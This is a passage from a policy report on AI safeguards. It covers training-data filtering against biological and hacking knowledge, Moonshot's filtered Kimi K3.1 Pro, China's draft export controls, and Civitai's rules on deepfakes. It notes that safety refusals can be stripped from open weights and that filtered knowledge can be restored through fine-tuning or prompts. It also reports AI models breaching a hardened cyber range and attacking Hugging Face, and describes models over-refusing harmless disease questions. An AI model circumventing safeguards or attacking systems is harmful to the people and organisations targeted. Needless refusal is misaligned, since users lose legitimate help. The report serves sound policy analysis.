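Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Deep Ignorance describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. This is a reasonable way to count, but the difference is still less than three percentage points, and the unfiltered model didn't know much to begin with.

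At that setting, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in the useful abilities they tested. When they made the filter too strict, performance dropped most in ordinary chemistry and biology. Developers can therefore remove some dangerous knowledge without obvious damage, but removing more mainly hurts students and scientists in those fields.

A classifier's test results were also a poor guide to how well it would filter. A large Claude model with written instructions did best at sorting made-up harmful documents from harmless ones. But when the team used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained without any filter. The team suspects that real documents differed too much from the made-up ones. To find out whether a filter works, a developer may have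 to train a second model without it, which most won't want to pay for.

The study didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge. That omission matters less for Claude, whose weights are private, than it would for an open model.

### Stronger methods and O'Brien's reassessment

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, later tried to make knowledge removed by filtering harder to restore, using medicine as their test subject. While training a model on filtered data, they repeatedly adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. Fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model to match an unfiltered model's performance on medical papers then took over 20 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone.

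It is less clear how well these methods work in larger models and other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger models. That is encouraging, but the paper describes the same question as still open for models trained on biological sequences instead of text. Casper and colleagues describe research on safety tools for open-weight models as generally limited.

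In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, wrote that data filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models. His own experiments had shown that attackers can still fine-tune a model on the missing material or put that material in the prompt. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. He thought a robust solution would also have to stop a model from reasoning about the material when someone supplies it, and nobody yet knows how to do that in a way that survives tampering.

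O'Brien's paper reported these limits, but he thought its emphasis had been too optimistic. He took back the footnote about search tools. He wrote that in the summer of 2025 he had been thinking of chatbots, which gave little help to someone who already had the relevant documents. A year later he was using Claude to run his experiments around the clock and found it tremendously helpful, even though he could write the code himself. Similarly, an attacker who could read the papers might still gain a great deal from a model that reads them too.

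His change of mind is persuasive because it rests on improvements in the surrounding software, not on a new failure of the filter. The filtered models lack the same knowledge they lacked in 2025, but that lack now provides less protection. He still thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time, but not as models become more capable. A better model needs fewer hints and may be able to work out some of what the developer removed.

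### A gap instead of a refusal

Hartford objected to a model on his own computer that argued with him. A gap in a model's knowledge involves no argument and no judgement about whether the user deserves an answer. Like Stability AI's filter, it also doesn't interfere with the user's computer.

Leaving this knowledge out may also give users more freedom elsewhere. Developers often train models to refuse harmless questions about disease because the same model could answer dangerous ones. If it couldn't, they would have less reason to make it cautious about the whole subject. An advocate of user control might therefore accept a model that lacks one narrow subject but answers everything else. EleutherAI seems to have had a similar idea, since it wanted safeguards that respect "the philosophical desires and technological needs of the open AI community".

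OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss but didn't give users fewer refusals in exchange. It also trained the two gpt-oss models to refuse so often that they had the lowest scores on Nous's RefusalBench. Users can remove the refusals themselves and keep the filtered model, but OpenAI hasn't agreed to that trade.

Users may not notice the gaps that filtering leaves in a model's knowledge. After a refusal, they at least know to look elsewhere, but a model that lacks a fact may make one up. A medical student who asks a filtered model about an infection might get a confident but wrong answer. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b without web access on short factual questions about many subjects, and it answered 78% incorrectly. The questions were unrelated to the filter, but the result suggests that the model often guesses when it doesn't know.

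### A limit that users can't easily lift

The main objection to filtering from the standpoint of user control is that it takes a choice away from everyone. People can ignore a licence, and they can remove a model's refusals with Heretic in a few minutes. They can restore missing knowledge only if they have the right documents, suitable computers and enough skill, and EleutherAI's attempt with 300 million tokens didn't restore all of it. Hartford wanted a base model without anyone's values so that each group could build on it, but a filter puts one group's values into the base.

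The people most affected, including vaccine researchers, hospital laboratories and biosecurity experts who try to prevent attacks, have good reasons to want the knowledge. Every improvement in tamper resistance also makes the model less useful to them. Glarou and Jaggi's experiment used medicine as a stand-in for something dangerous, but a doctor fine-tuning that model for a clinic would need the same twentyfold increase in text as an attacker.

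The weakness that troubles O'Brien is of some help to these users. A virologist who has the papers can put them in the prompt, and a filtered model will answer questions about them nearly as well as an unfiltered one. Filtering therefore hinders well-informed people relatively little, whether they are legitimate users or attackers. It most affects people who know too little to find the documents, and they are the right people to stop if the worry is that a model could turn novices into serious threats.

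A company that keeps its weights private can treat these groups differently. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a database of dual-use papers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. It reports that a developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently, but that an adversary would find this expensive.

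Open-weight developers could copy part of this by publishing a filtered model and lending a complete one to vetted laboratories. But the scientists there would then depend on the developer's permission, which many of them wanted to avoid by using open weights. If the developer instead gave them the weights to keep, a single leak would make the complete model available to everyone.

Developers might also filter out other kinds of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies because precise facts come from only a small share of the training documents. This is true of facts about dangerous biology, and also of facts about a massacre that a government would prefer people to forget. Perplexity was able to retrain DeepSeek's R1 to discuss subjects censored in China because plenty of uncensored writing about them was available, but a user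 who didn't know that a subject was missing would have no reason to try this.

Developers have begun to extend the method to other subjects, as Moonshot did with hacking for Kimi K3.1 Pro. An advocate who accepts a filter for biological weapons can reasonably insist that the developer say what it removed. EleutherAI largely did this by publishing its code, models and method, though it withheld the filtered documents as a precaution. OpenAI's description of its filter is too vague for users to tell what knowledge the model lacks.

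### Does one more model make a difference?

Advocates of open weights often appeal to marginal risk, arguing that a model adds little danger when people can already find the same knowledge in libraries, on websites and in other models.

OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it released gpt-oss. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of the three matched or nearly matched the release version of gpt-oss. The maliciously fine-tuned version generally scored highest, but not by much. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk without substantially advancing what open models could do.

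The comparison was uneven because OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the Chinese models for harm or given them the same tools. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it is, which supports the decision to release it. But the tests also underestimated what a determined attacker could do with the Chinese models. A small difference between gpt-oss and these already available models is reassuring only if they are fairly safe.

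The standard also shifts with each release. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and the company added them to its comparison. This reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss, although nothing about gpt-oss had changed. Suppose every developer may release a model that scores up to three points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best open model so far. After ten releases, the best open model could score 30 points higher without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should consider absolute risk as well.

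Comparing a model with public information, rather than with other models, supports the argument less well than it used to. A library contains many facts that most people could never use, because they don't know which ones matter or what to do when something fails. OpenAI chose tests that focus on these practical difficulties, such as finding the error in a laboratory procedure. A model that could solve such problems would offer more than a library does, even if every fact it used were in print. O'Brien reached a similar conclusion about his own footnote.

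The benefit of filtering also depends on what other open models are available. If an unfiltered one is just as good, attackers can download it instead, as offenders did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and filtering protects hardly anyone while still inconveniencing virologists. Filtering achieves the most in a model that is well ahead of every other open model. But a developer has to filter the data before training, when it can't be sure how good its model will be or what competitors will have released by the time training ends.

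## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hacking data from an open model

In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced that it had removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large open-weight language model, while keeping general coding tasks. According to The Indian Express, the company did not want its published weights to advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier is the most that any existing model can do, so a model may be very good at hacking and still meet the aim if others are better.

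### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which the company released in July. Most of the extra training was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. The model attempts these tasks in environments such as a simulated computer on which it can run commands.

As this training grew, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general mid-training data and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning environments. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and the final training.

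Moonshot removed the hacking material, so the model trained on less text about attacks and got less practice at carrying them out. The practice probably matters a great deal, since exploits seldom work the first time and a model has to learn what to do when one fails.

Any filter that keeps ordinary code will leave a model with some hacking ability, because knowing how a program handles memory is part of knowing how to break it. The filter also couldn't remove what Kimi K3 had learned before the extra training began. EleutherAI avoided that problem by training its models from scratch.

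### What the internal test measured

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, xdev-bench-hard. According to Maier, each task concerns a recently disclosed flaw in software such as Node.js or the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run an attacker's code while protections against such attacks are switched on.

A version trained with the hacking data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. Its success rate was about a tenth lower, and its failure rate was twice as high.

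An attacker who needs only one working exploit, against almost any target, would hardly notice the difference. It matters more to an attacker who must get through several defences in a row. If an attack needed five exploits, each succeeding independently at these rates, the chance that all five worked would fall from 61% to 35%. Real attackers can retry or look for another way in, so the practical effect is probably smaller.

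The difference may also amount to very few tasks. Moonshot's table of results, reprinted in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, includes two other Chinese models on the same test. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 18, 17 and 12), though a test with 42 or 63 tasks would also fit. If there were 21, the model passed two fewer tasks without the data, which could easily be due to chance.

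| Model | Weights | xdev-bench-hard | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | Not released | 90.5 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 85.7 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 81.0 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 57.1 | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | – | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | – | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | – | 100 | 42.4 |

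Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks in one exploit test and 21% in another, so neither percentage measures how dangerous the model is. Its results are more informative when compared with the unfiltered version's, but The Indian Express noted that nobody outside the company had verified the comparison.

Moonshot acknowledged that the filtered model still outperformed Kimi K3. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, had jointly tested Kimi K3 in July for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

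The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did not manage to run arbitrary code in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that had no active defenders. No comparable outside test of Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have appeared by early December.

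### The published weights

Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, the deadline it had set. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next morning. The model has its own licence, which allows people to use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute it.

Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two commercial conditions on using the model. A company that offers the model to others as a service and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Neither condition would stop anyone from training hacking skills back into the model.

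The model's size is a bigger obstacle. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and ITHome puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which is still far too large for a home computer to run. Most people will therefore use it through a company that hosts it and can close their accounts. A well-funded criminal group could rent the machines, though retraining the model would cost much more than running it.

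Such a group would find training material more easily than someone trying to restore knowledge of biological weapons. Security researchers publish many old flaws along with working exploits, and a program can check whether an exploit succeeded, which suits reinforcement learning. O'Brien thinks filtering alone is not enough even for biology, and hacking looks like a harder case. It is unclear whether anyone has retrained Kimi K3.1 Pro for this purpose.

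### A limit that moves with the best models

Maier reports a more specific version of Moonshot's standard, that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company's table doesn't establish this, because the three closed models in it all came out in September, less than two months before the announcement. The table shows only that Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the newest closed models on hacking.

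A developer could instead set an absolute limit, such as never releasing a model that can take over a well-defended company network by itself. That limit would stay the same whatever competitors did, whereas Moonshot's rises whenever another company releases a better model, even if the world's software is no safer.

AI models' hacking ability can rise quickly. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network that AISI had hardened against attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did the same for $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody was watching the network and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI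 intended.

By December, GPT-6 Astra had been public for about three months. An open model slightly weaker than Astra would then meet Moonshot's standard, even though the same model would have been well beyond the frontier in July. The standard makes the marginal-risk argument a rule for releases, so, like that argument, it allows small increases in capability to add up.

The three-month standard may also require very little of most developers. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), AISI found that recent open models perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer with a typical lag would meet the standard without removing anything, so it matters mainly to developers that are about to catch up. Moonshot may be one of them, since Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude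 Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test.

A more serious difficulty is that AISI tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards switched off, and ordinary customers can't use them that way. By contrast, anyone who has an open model's weights can remove its refusals. A criminal may therefore get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one, so releasing an open model can increase what that criminal can do even if it is no more capable than the best existing models.

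A better standard would compare a new open model with other open models. Moonshot's filter looks more useful by that standard, because the unfiltered version scored above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the internal test and the released version scored below it. But if the test has only 21 tasks, each version's score differed from DeepSeek's by just one task.

### Why defenders object

Limiting a model's hacking skill affects far more people with legitimate uses than limiting its knowledge of dangerous pathogens or its ability to make child abuse images. Nearly every organisation runs software that someone might attack. Knowledge of dangerous pathogens also has defensive uses, but few people work on them, and nobody needs a model that makes child abuse images to protect children from such images.

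Suppose a small hospital still uses a booking system whose maker went out of business years ago, and its one IT administrator wants a model to search the code for flaws. A criminal would ask for the same search and differ from the administrator only in what they did next. Moonshot similarly argued in its announcement that open weights help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

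Open weights suit this work because the administrator can keep the code on the hospital's own machines, and no provider can refuse a request because it resembles an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July, The Decoder reported.

The reasons for the usual exceptions also don't apply well to hacking. A hospital administrator who attacks the hospital's own system has no unwilling victim, and people who condemn break-ins don't usually condemn security research. Most damage from hacking is reversible, though an attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill. Someone who wants an exception for hacking has to rely mainly on the scale of the harm and show that attackers would gain more from the skill than defenders would.

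That balance probably depends on who acts faster. Once a flaw is public, an attacker needs only one working exploit, while defenders have to patch every machine that runs the software. Moonshot's test is closer to the attacker's task, because it requires a working exploit for a known flaw. But defenders also write exploits, to convince a vendor that a flaw is serious or to check that a patch works.

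A filter could in principle remove training data on exploits and keep data on finding and repairing flaws. Moonshot says it removed cyber-related data in general, so the model probably lost some defensive skill too. According to ABC Color, the company says the model can still identify security flaws, though less well than other advanced models. A hospital that wants the best available model for security audits therefore has a reason to choose a different one.

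### Protection or reassurance

The main argument for Moonshot's measure is that it delays the spread of hacking ability, which the company says should be gradual. If closed models reach a new level first, software makers can use them to repair flaws before anyone can download an equally capable model. A model that fails twice as often may also force an attacker to spend more on each success. Moonshot also published a comparison with an unfiltered version of the same model. Maier considers such comparisons rare and thinks people could ask other developers for them.

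The case against it is that the model is still very good at writing exploits. Maier calls 81% a high figure for weights that anyone can download, and considers the result more modest than Moonshot suggests. The new model is better at hacking than Kimi K3, and worse only than a version that Moonshot never released. The title of Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the new model is worse at hacking than Kimi K3.

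Others doubt that developers can still contain AI's hacking abilities. According to Lawfare, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, believes that governments can no longer keep these abilities away from malicious people. Lawfare agrees, because open models are already extremely useful for attacks.

That is a good reason for the hospital to repair its software now, but a delay still has some value, since the next model may find flaws that today's can't. Moonshot's filter seems worth having if it hinders ordinary programmers as little as the company suggests, though it gives defenders almost no reason to relax.

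### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, a week before Moonshot's announcement, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that are banned from export or need an export licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) counts 23 that concern AI. Moonshot could hardly have retrained its model in a week, so the proposal probably didn't prompt the filter unless the company knew about it in advance.

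The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malware, but only restrict exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. It therefore treats writing malware, the more clearly offensive skill, differently from finding vulnerabilities, the skill defenders need most. Moonshot's filter apparently didn't make this distinction.

The rule would also restrict exports of the core technology of some large models, including their weights. The Straits Times reports that it covers models that were trained on "important data" and have at least two trillion parameters, or that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Important data is an official category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Kimi K3.1 Pro is large enough, but outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot used any important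 data to train it.

The government doesn't seem to want to end open releases. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the commerce ministry has said the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases. For new open-source work, the ministry promises to license exports automatically once a company registers. This is somewhat at odds with its warning about malicious groups acquiring the technology, since they can download published weights as easily as anyone else.

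Registration became compulsory on the day the ministries published the draft, while the public still had a month to comment. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds that what counts as an export is less clear for a model than for a physical good. Moonshot put its weights online during the comment period, and it is uncertain whether the company had to register first.

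The effect of the draft's thresholds would also change over time. A fixed limit of two trillion parameters will cover more models as models get larger, and Alibaba already plans some with five to ten trillion. A rule about the world's top ten will always cover roughly the same number. Moonshot's own standard becomes more permissive whenever its competitors' models improve.

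## Civitai: rules set under pressure from payment processors

Civitai, a hub for image models, changed many of its rules in 2025 because payment companies demanded it, whereas Moonshot decided for itself what to leave out of its model.

Civitai is a website, opened in 2022, where people share image models and LoRAs, post the pictures they make, and generate new ones on the company's machines. By November 2024 it had about three million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer's *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026). Its investors include Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

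Civitai sells memberships and a currency called Buzz, which costs a dollar per thousand and can be spent on things like generating images. It pays part of its revenue to the people who make models. Someone who runs a downloaded LoRA at home can generate images without Buzz, but other people's card payments help fund the site that hosts the file and give the LoRA's maker a reason to publish.

### Bounties for models of real people

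In 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users describe a model or picture they want and offer Buzz for the best one. Many of the early requests were for models of celebrities and influencers, nearly all of them women, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*. One was for a model of Michele Alves, an Instagram influencer, who called it "beyond hurtful" and didn't know what she could do about it. Another was for a model of a private person with no significant online presence.

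Ghosh and colleagues later collected nearly all the bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025 that were still public. They counted a bounty as adult if Civitai had rated any example picture R or higher, or if the text asked for adult content. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort the bounties with milder pictures by theme, and a person checked every request that the model had identified as targeting a real person.

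| Kind of bounty | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All bounties | 4,847 | 100% |
| For a LoRA | 2,984 | 62% |
| For finished images | 1,475 | 30% |
| For adult content of any kind | about 2,300 | 48% |
| For the likeness of a real person | 323 | 7% |
| For the likeness of a woman | 289 | 89% of the 323 |
| For the likeness of a real person, with adult content | 24 | 7% of the 323 |

Some of the adult requests weren't sexual, since Civitai's R rating also covers graphic violence. The overall share is a little lower than the "more than half" that Biometric Update reported. Adult requests first made up most of a week's bounties around September 2024, and their share kept rising.

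The count of 24 adult requests for real people is probably too low. GPT-4.1 refused to process extremely explicit pictures, so for bounties that Civitai had rated as adult, the researchers gave it only the titles and descriptions. The researchers could have missed a request that identified its target only in a picture.

Requests that aren't explicit can still be useful for abuse. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Maiberg (2025) describes what he saw in online communities that make nonconsensual pornography. Civitai had always forbidden users to produce such images, but it hosted LoRAs of real people and LoRAs for particular sex acts. People downloaded one of each, combined them on their own or rented computers, and posted the results elsewhere. Mostaque's worry about combination applied here too, except that users were combining two files that Civitai allowed.

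Civitai could prevent some combinations on its own machines. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes an add-on that Civitai applied automatically to requests with mature themes, to steer the model away from drawing children. The company had no such control over files people had downloaded.

Bounties were also only a small part of the supply. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 models on Civitai labeled "celebrity", which people had downloaded almost 15 million times. Four in five were LoRAs. Almost half of the uploaders had posted only one such model, so Civitai couldn't have solved the problem just by banning its most prolific users.

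Civitai's own rules did little to stop this. It placed a notice on some bounties involving real people, allowing only work-safe images and giving the person depicted a way to have the bounty removed. The notice appeared on 86% of the milder bounties but only 58% of the adult ones. Civitai banned all bounties for real people in August 2024, but users kept posting them, and some were still online when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper.

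The bounties can't have been worth much to Civitai. They paid about $6 each on average, and the researchers could trace only about $27,000 in total, though some people also paid privately. Weak enforcement more likely came from the cost of checking requests, or from reluctance to drive away users who spent money on other things.

### What each company fears

Payment processors have to answer to card networks such as Visa and Mastercard for what their client sites sell. If a network thinks a processor has been careless, it can fine the processor or, at worst, bar it from the network.

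Card networks mainly fear damage to their reputations and lawsuits accusing them of profiting from abuse. Processors fear penalties from the networks, and sites fear losing their processors. Processors and sites can reduce their own risk by being stricter than the company above them requires, so a rule may become broader as it passes from network to site.

A payment processor might want a whole category of content gone, including the lawful part, because it earns the same fee on an adult comic as on a landscape but takes on more risk. As an invented example, suppose a site sells $500,000 of credit a month and its processor keeps 2%, or $120,000 a year. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year of a scandal that costs the processor $20 million in fines, legal fees and lost clients. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, so the processor is better off without the site. Moderation would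 have to reduce the risk by 40% for the processor to break even, and the processor would largely have to trust the site's word that it had.

Civitai (2025) wrote in October 2025 that payment processors had told it in January to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments.

### The spring of 2025

Civitai tried a smaller concession. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it banned depictions of incest, self-harm, guns pointed at people, and "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis, along with fetishes involving urine, vomit, menstruation or diapers. Civitai said that "some things have to change in order to continue operating" and cited growing scrutiny from regulators, legislators and the public.

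Civitai didn't yet ban models of real people, but it stopped their makers from earning money on them and made the models harder to find. These priorities were odd if the aim was to protect people, because the site still hosted LoRAs of thousands of actual women when it no longer allowed a picture of an invented adult in a diaper.

Despite the concession, Civitai announced on 20 May that its card processor would stop serving it on 23 May, and the processor left a day early. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai blamed payment companies that classify AI sites as high risk, especially those that allow adult content, "even when it's legal and moderated". It said its users' actions were not the cause.

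That differs from Biometric Update's explanation, which was the nonconsensual content on the site. Civitai had an obvious interest in its own version, and because it didn't name the processor, outsiders can't easily check which account is right. The company had moved to a payment provider called Paddle the previous August, as it announced in *Paddle* (2024), but it didn't identify Paddle as the processor that left in any of its May notices. Both accounts may be partly true, since a processor worried about nonconsensual images might find it easiest to avoid all adult material.

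Civitai kept its new bans after losing the processor for card payments that they were meant to satisfy. When users asked why, Civitai said that specialist processors, which serve clients that others consider too risky, wouldn't begin talks without the bans.

On 22 May Civitai went further and announced it was removing every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) applied the ban even to pictures suitable for children, and to fan art of characters such as Indiana Jones if it showed Harrison Ford. Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be finished that week.

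The announcement also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law on nonconsensual intimate imagery that President Trump had signed a few days before. These laws may have made payment companies more cautious, and might eventually have led Civitai to ban the models. But Civitai attributed the one-week deadline to the payment companies, so they probably determined when it removed the models.

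Tensor.Art, another site for making images and sharing models, followed in July, less than two months after Civitai's new rules. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art was "temporarily" restricting pornographic material and depictions of celebrities. The site also switched off a feature that let people copy their models from Civitai. In a statement that 404 Media (2025) quoted, Tensor.Art blamed "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations" and said the import feature had drawn it into the controversy.

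### Two sites and two ways to pay

Without card payments, Civitai turned to cryptocurrency and gift cards, and it planned direct bank transfers for American users. These were poor substitutes, and by Civitai's count the number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. The company had warned model makers in May that their share of its revenue would probably shrink, so the payment companies also reduced the income of people they had never dealt with.

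In October 2025 Civitai turned Civitai Green, previously a filtered view of the main site, into a separate work-safe site that accepted card payments through Stripe. It also stopped people from using free Buzz to generate adult images on the main site. Its reasons included the payment processors' requirements and concern that bad actors were using free Buzz to test its safety systems.

Civitai called the main site "freedom-first" and said it was tired of asking for permission. It hoped eventually to let thousands of communities run their own versions of Civitai under their own rules, so that no processor, government "or any other gatekeeper" could shut them down. That wording puts elected governments in the same category as payment companies. The plan would make it hard for anyone to enforce the limits Civitai accepts, such as the one on child abuse material.

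In April 2026 the company reorganised its sites again. According to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, civitai.com became the work-safe site and all mature content moved to civitai.red, largely because of pressure from payment processors. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* adds that civitai.red takes only cryptocurrency. Sogni is trying to win over Civitai's users, so its claim warrants some caution.

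Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's weekly updates, describes the two sites as of November 2026. They have separate terms of service and use different kinds of Buzz. The updates mention members paying by card and cryptocurrency deposits, but don't make clear whether civitai.red accepts cards. Users can still post bounties, and that month Civitai began letting them commission work, such as a LoRA, from a maker they choose.

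Civitai's ban on depicting real people still appears to be in force, though the site hasn't fully enforced it. Biometric Update, citing MIT Technology Review, reported in early 2026 that requests for deepfakes and the responses to them were still available on the site.

The rules on fiction have begun to differ between civitai.com and civitai.red. On 25 September 2026 Civitai removed the ban on sexual content in a mind-altered state from civitai.red, but didn't change civitai.com's terms that day. Civitai.red still forbids depictions of non-consent and drugs in sexual content. Civitai also kept the incest rule and specified that it covers human and humanoid characters. In October it added a ban on violence against minors to both sites' terms, and civitai.com's terms now also name sexual content involving minors "in any style".

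If Sogni is right about payments, Civitai relaxed the hypnosis rule on the site where card companies had the least influence, which suggests that it never much wanted the rule. It kept the incest ban there, perhaps because it had come to agree with the ban or still hoped to attract a specialist processor.

The split would affect the illustrator in the first section, even though her comic shows only invented adults. In the summer of 2025, Civitai would have refused a scene in which two of her characters play at hypnosis, but it may now accept the scene on civitai.red. If that site doesn't take cards, she would need cryptocurrency to generate adult pictures there. She can avoid paying by running the model at home, as long as any LoRA she needs is still available.

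Since November 2026, makers have been able to give the same model a different title, description and cover on civitai.com and civitai.red, but both listings lead to the same files. A LoRA with a modest description on civitai.com can therefore be just as capable of generating sexual images as the one on civitai.red. Payment companies have had more effect on how Civitai presents its models and what people can pay for than on what many of the files can do.

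### Sorting the bans by reason

Advocates of user control could defend some of Civitai's bans much more easily than others. The table gives the best reason for each ban, regardless of what persuaded a payment processor. The law on sexual images of invented characters varies between countries, so only some entries mention it.

| What Civitai bans or has banned | Best reason for the ban | Do advocates defend the content? |
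|---|---|---|
| Nonconsensual sexual images of real people | Harm to an identifiable person; a growing number of laws | None of the advocates in this report does |
| All models and images of real people | Harm, when someone combines a model with a sexual one | Civitai did until May 2025 |
| Sexual content involving minors | Illegality and near-universal condemnation; harm, where it depicts a real child | Andreessen accepts a limit; none of the others defends it |
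| Self-harm | Possible harm to a vulnerable viewer | Hartford's argument for fiction covers some of it |
| Incest between invented adults | Mostly distaste | Hartford's arguments cover it where it is legal |
| Excretion fetishes and hypnosis | Distaste | Hartford's arguments cover them where they are legal |
| Guns pointed at people | Distaste, or fear of seeming to promote violence | Anyone who illustrates thrillers has reason to |

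The limit on sexual content involving minors is the least controversial, and payment processors didn't have to impose it on Civitai. When Civitai signed Safety by Design in 2024, it committed to combating such material throughout its AI systems.

Most of the spring 2025 list concerns invented adults, and the main objection to such pictures is that many people find them disgusting. Andreessen's standard of condemnation by virtually every society wouldn't justify banning a picture of a man pointing a gun, which appears on many film posters. Self-harm is a harder case. Nous Research gave Hermes 4 credit for refusing requests about it. Such a refusal can protect the person asking, but a ban on pictures also applies to a painter working through their own past.

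The ban on models of real people is the hardest to judge. Civitai wrote that it had "spoken at length about the value of likeness content", and much of that content was harmless, such as fan art of actors in their best-known roles. But Civitai can't tell what people will do with a LoRA after downloading it. A rule that allowed LoRAs of actresses for innocent use would also have allowed the files that Maiberg saw people combining with sexual ones.

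Requiring consent could be a better rule than a total ban, and Civitai says it is working with others in the industry on ways to verify consent. Ghosh and colleagues found four bounties that show why this is difficult. In three, the poster claimed to want a model of themselves. In the fourth, other users questioned the request, and the poster then said the pictures were of his wife. The site gave her no way to confirm this or object. A useful check would have to ask the person in the pictures instead of relying on the poster's word.

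### Censorship by payment companies

The argument that payment processors act as censors begins with the small number of card networks. A site can usually replace a host that drops it, but it has no comparable replacement for the main card networks if they consider it too risky. Civitai tried several alternatives and still lost more than half of its paying customers. 404 Media called payment processors the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily get online.

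The payment companies are unelected, and their decisions are hard to challenge. Model makers lost income, and some lost their files, because of demands they never saw from companies whose names they don't know. A court would at least require a law that people could read beforehand. Civitai now tells people which rule a removed file broke and lets them appeal, but an appeal can only settle whether Civitai applied the rule correctly. It can't change the payment company's reasons for wanting the rule.

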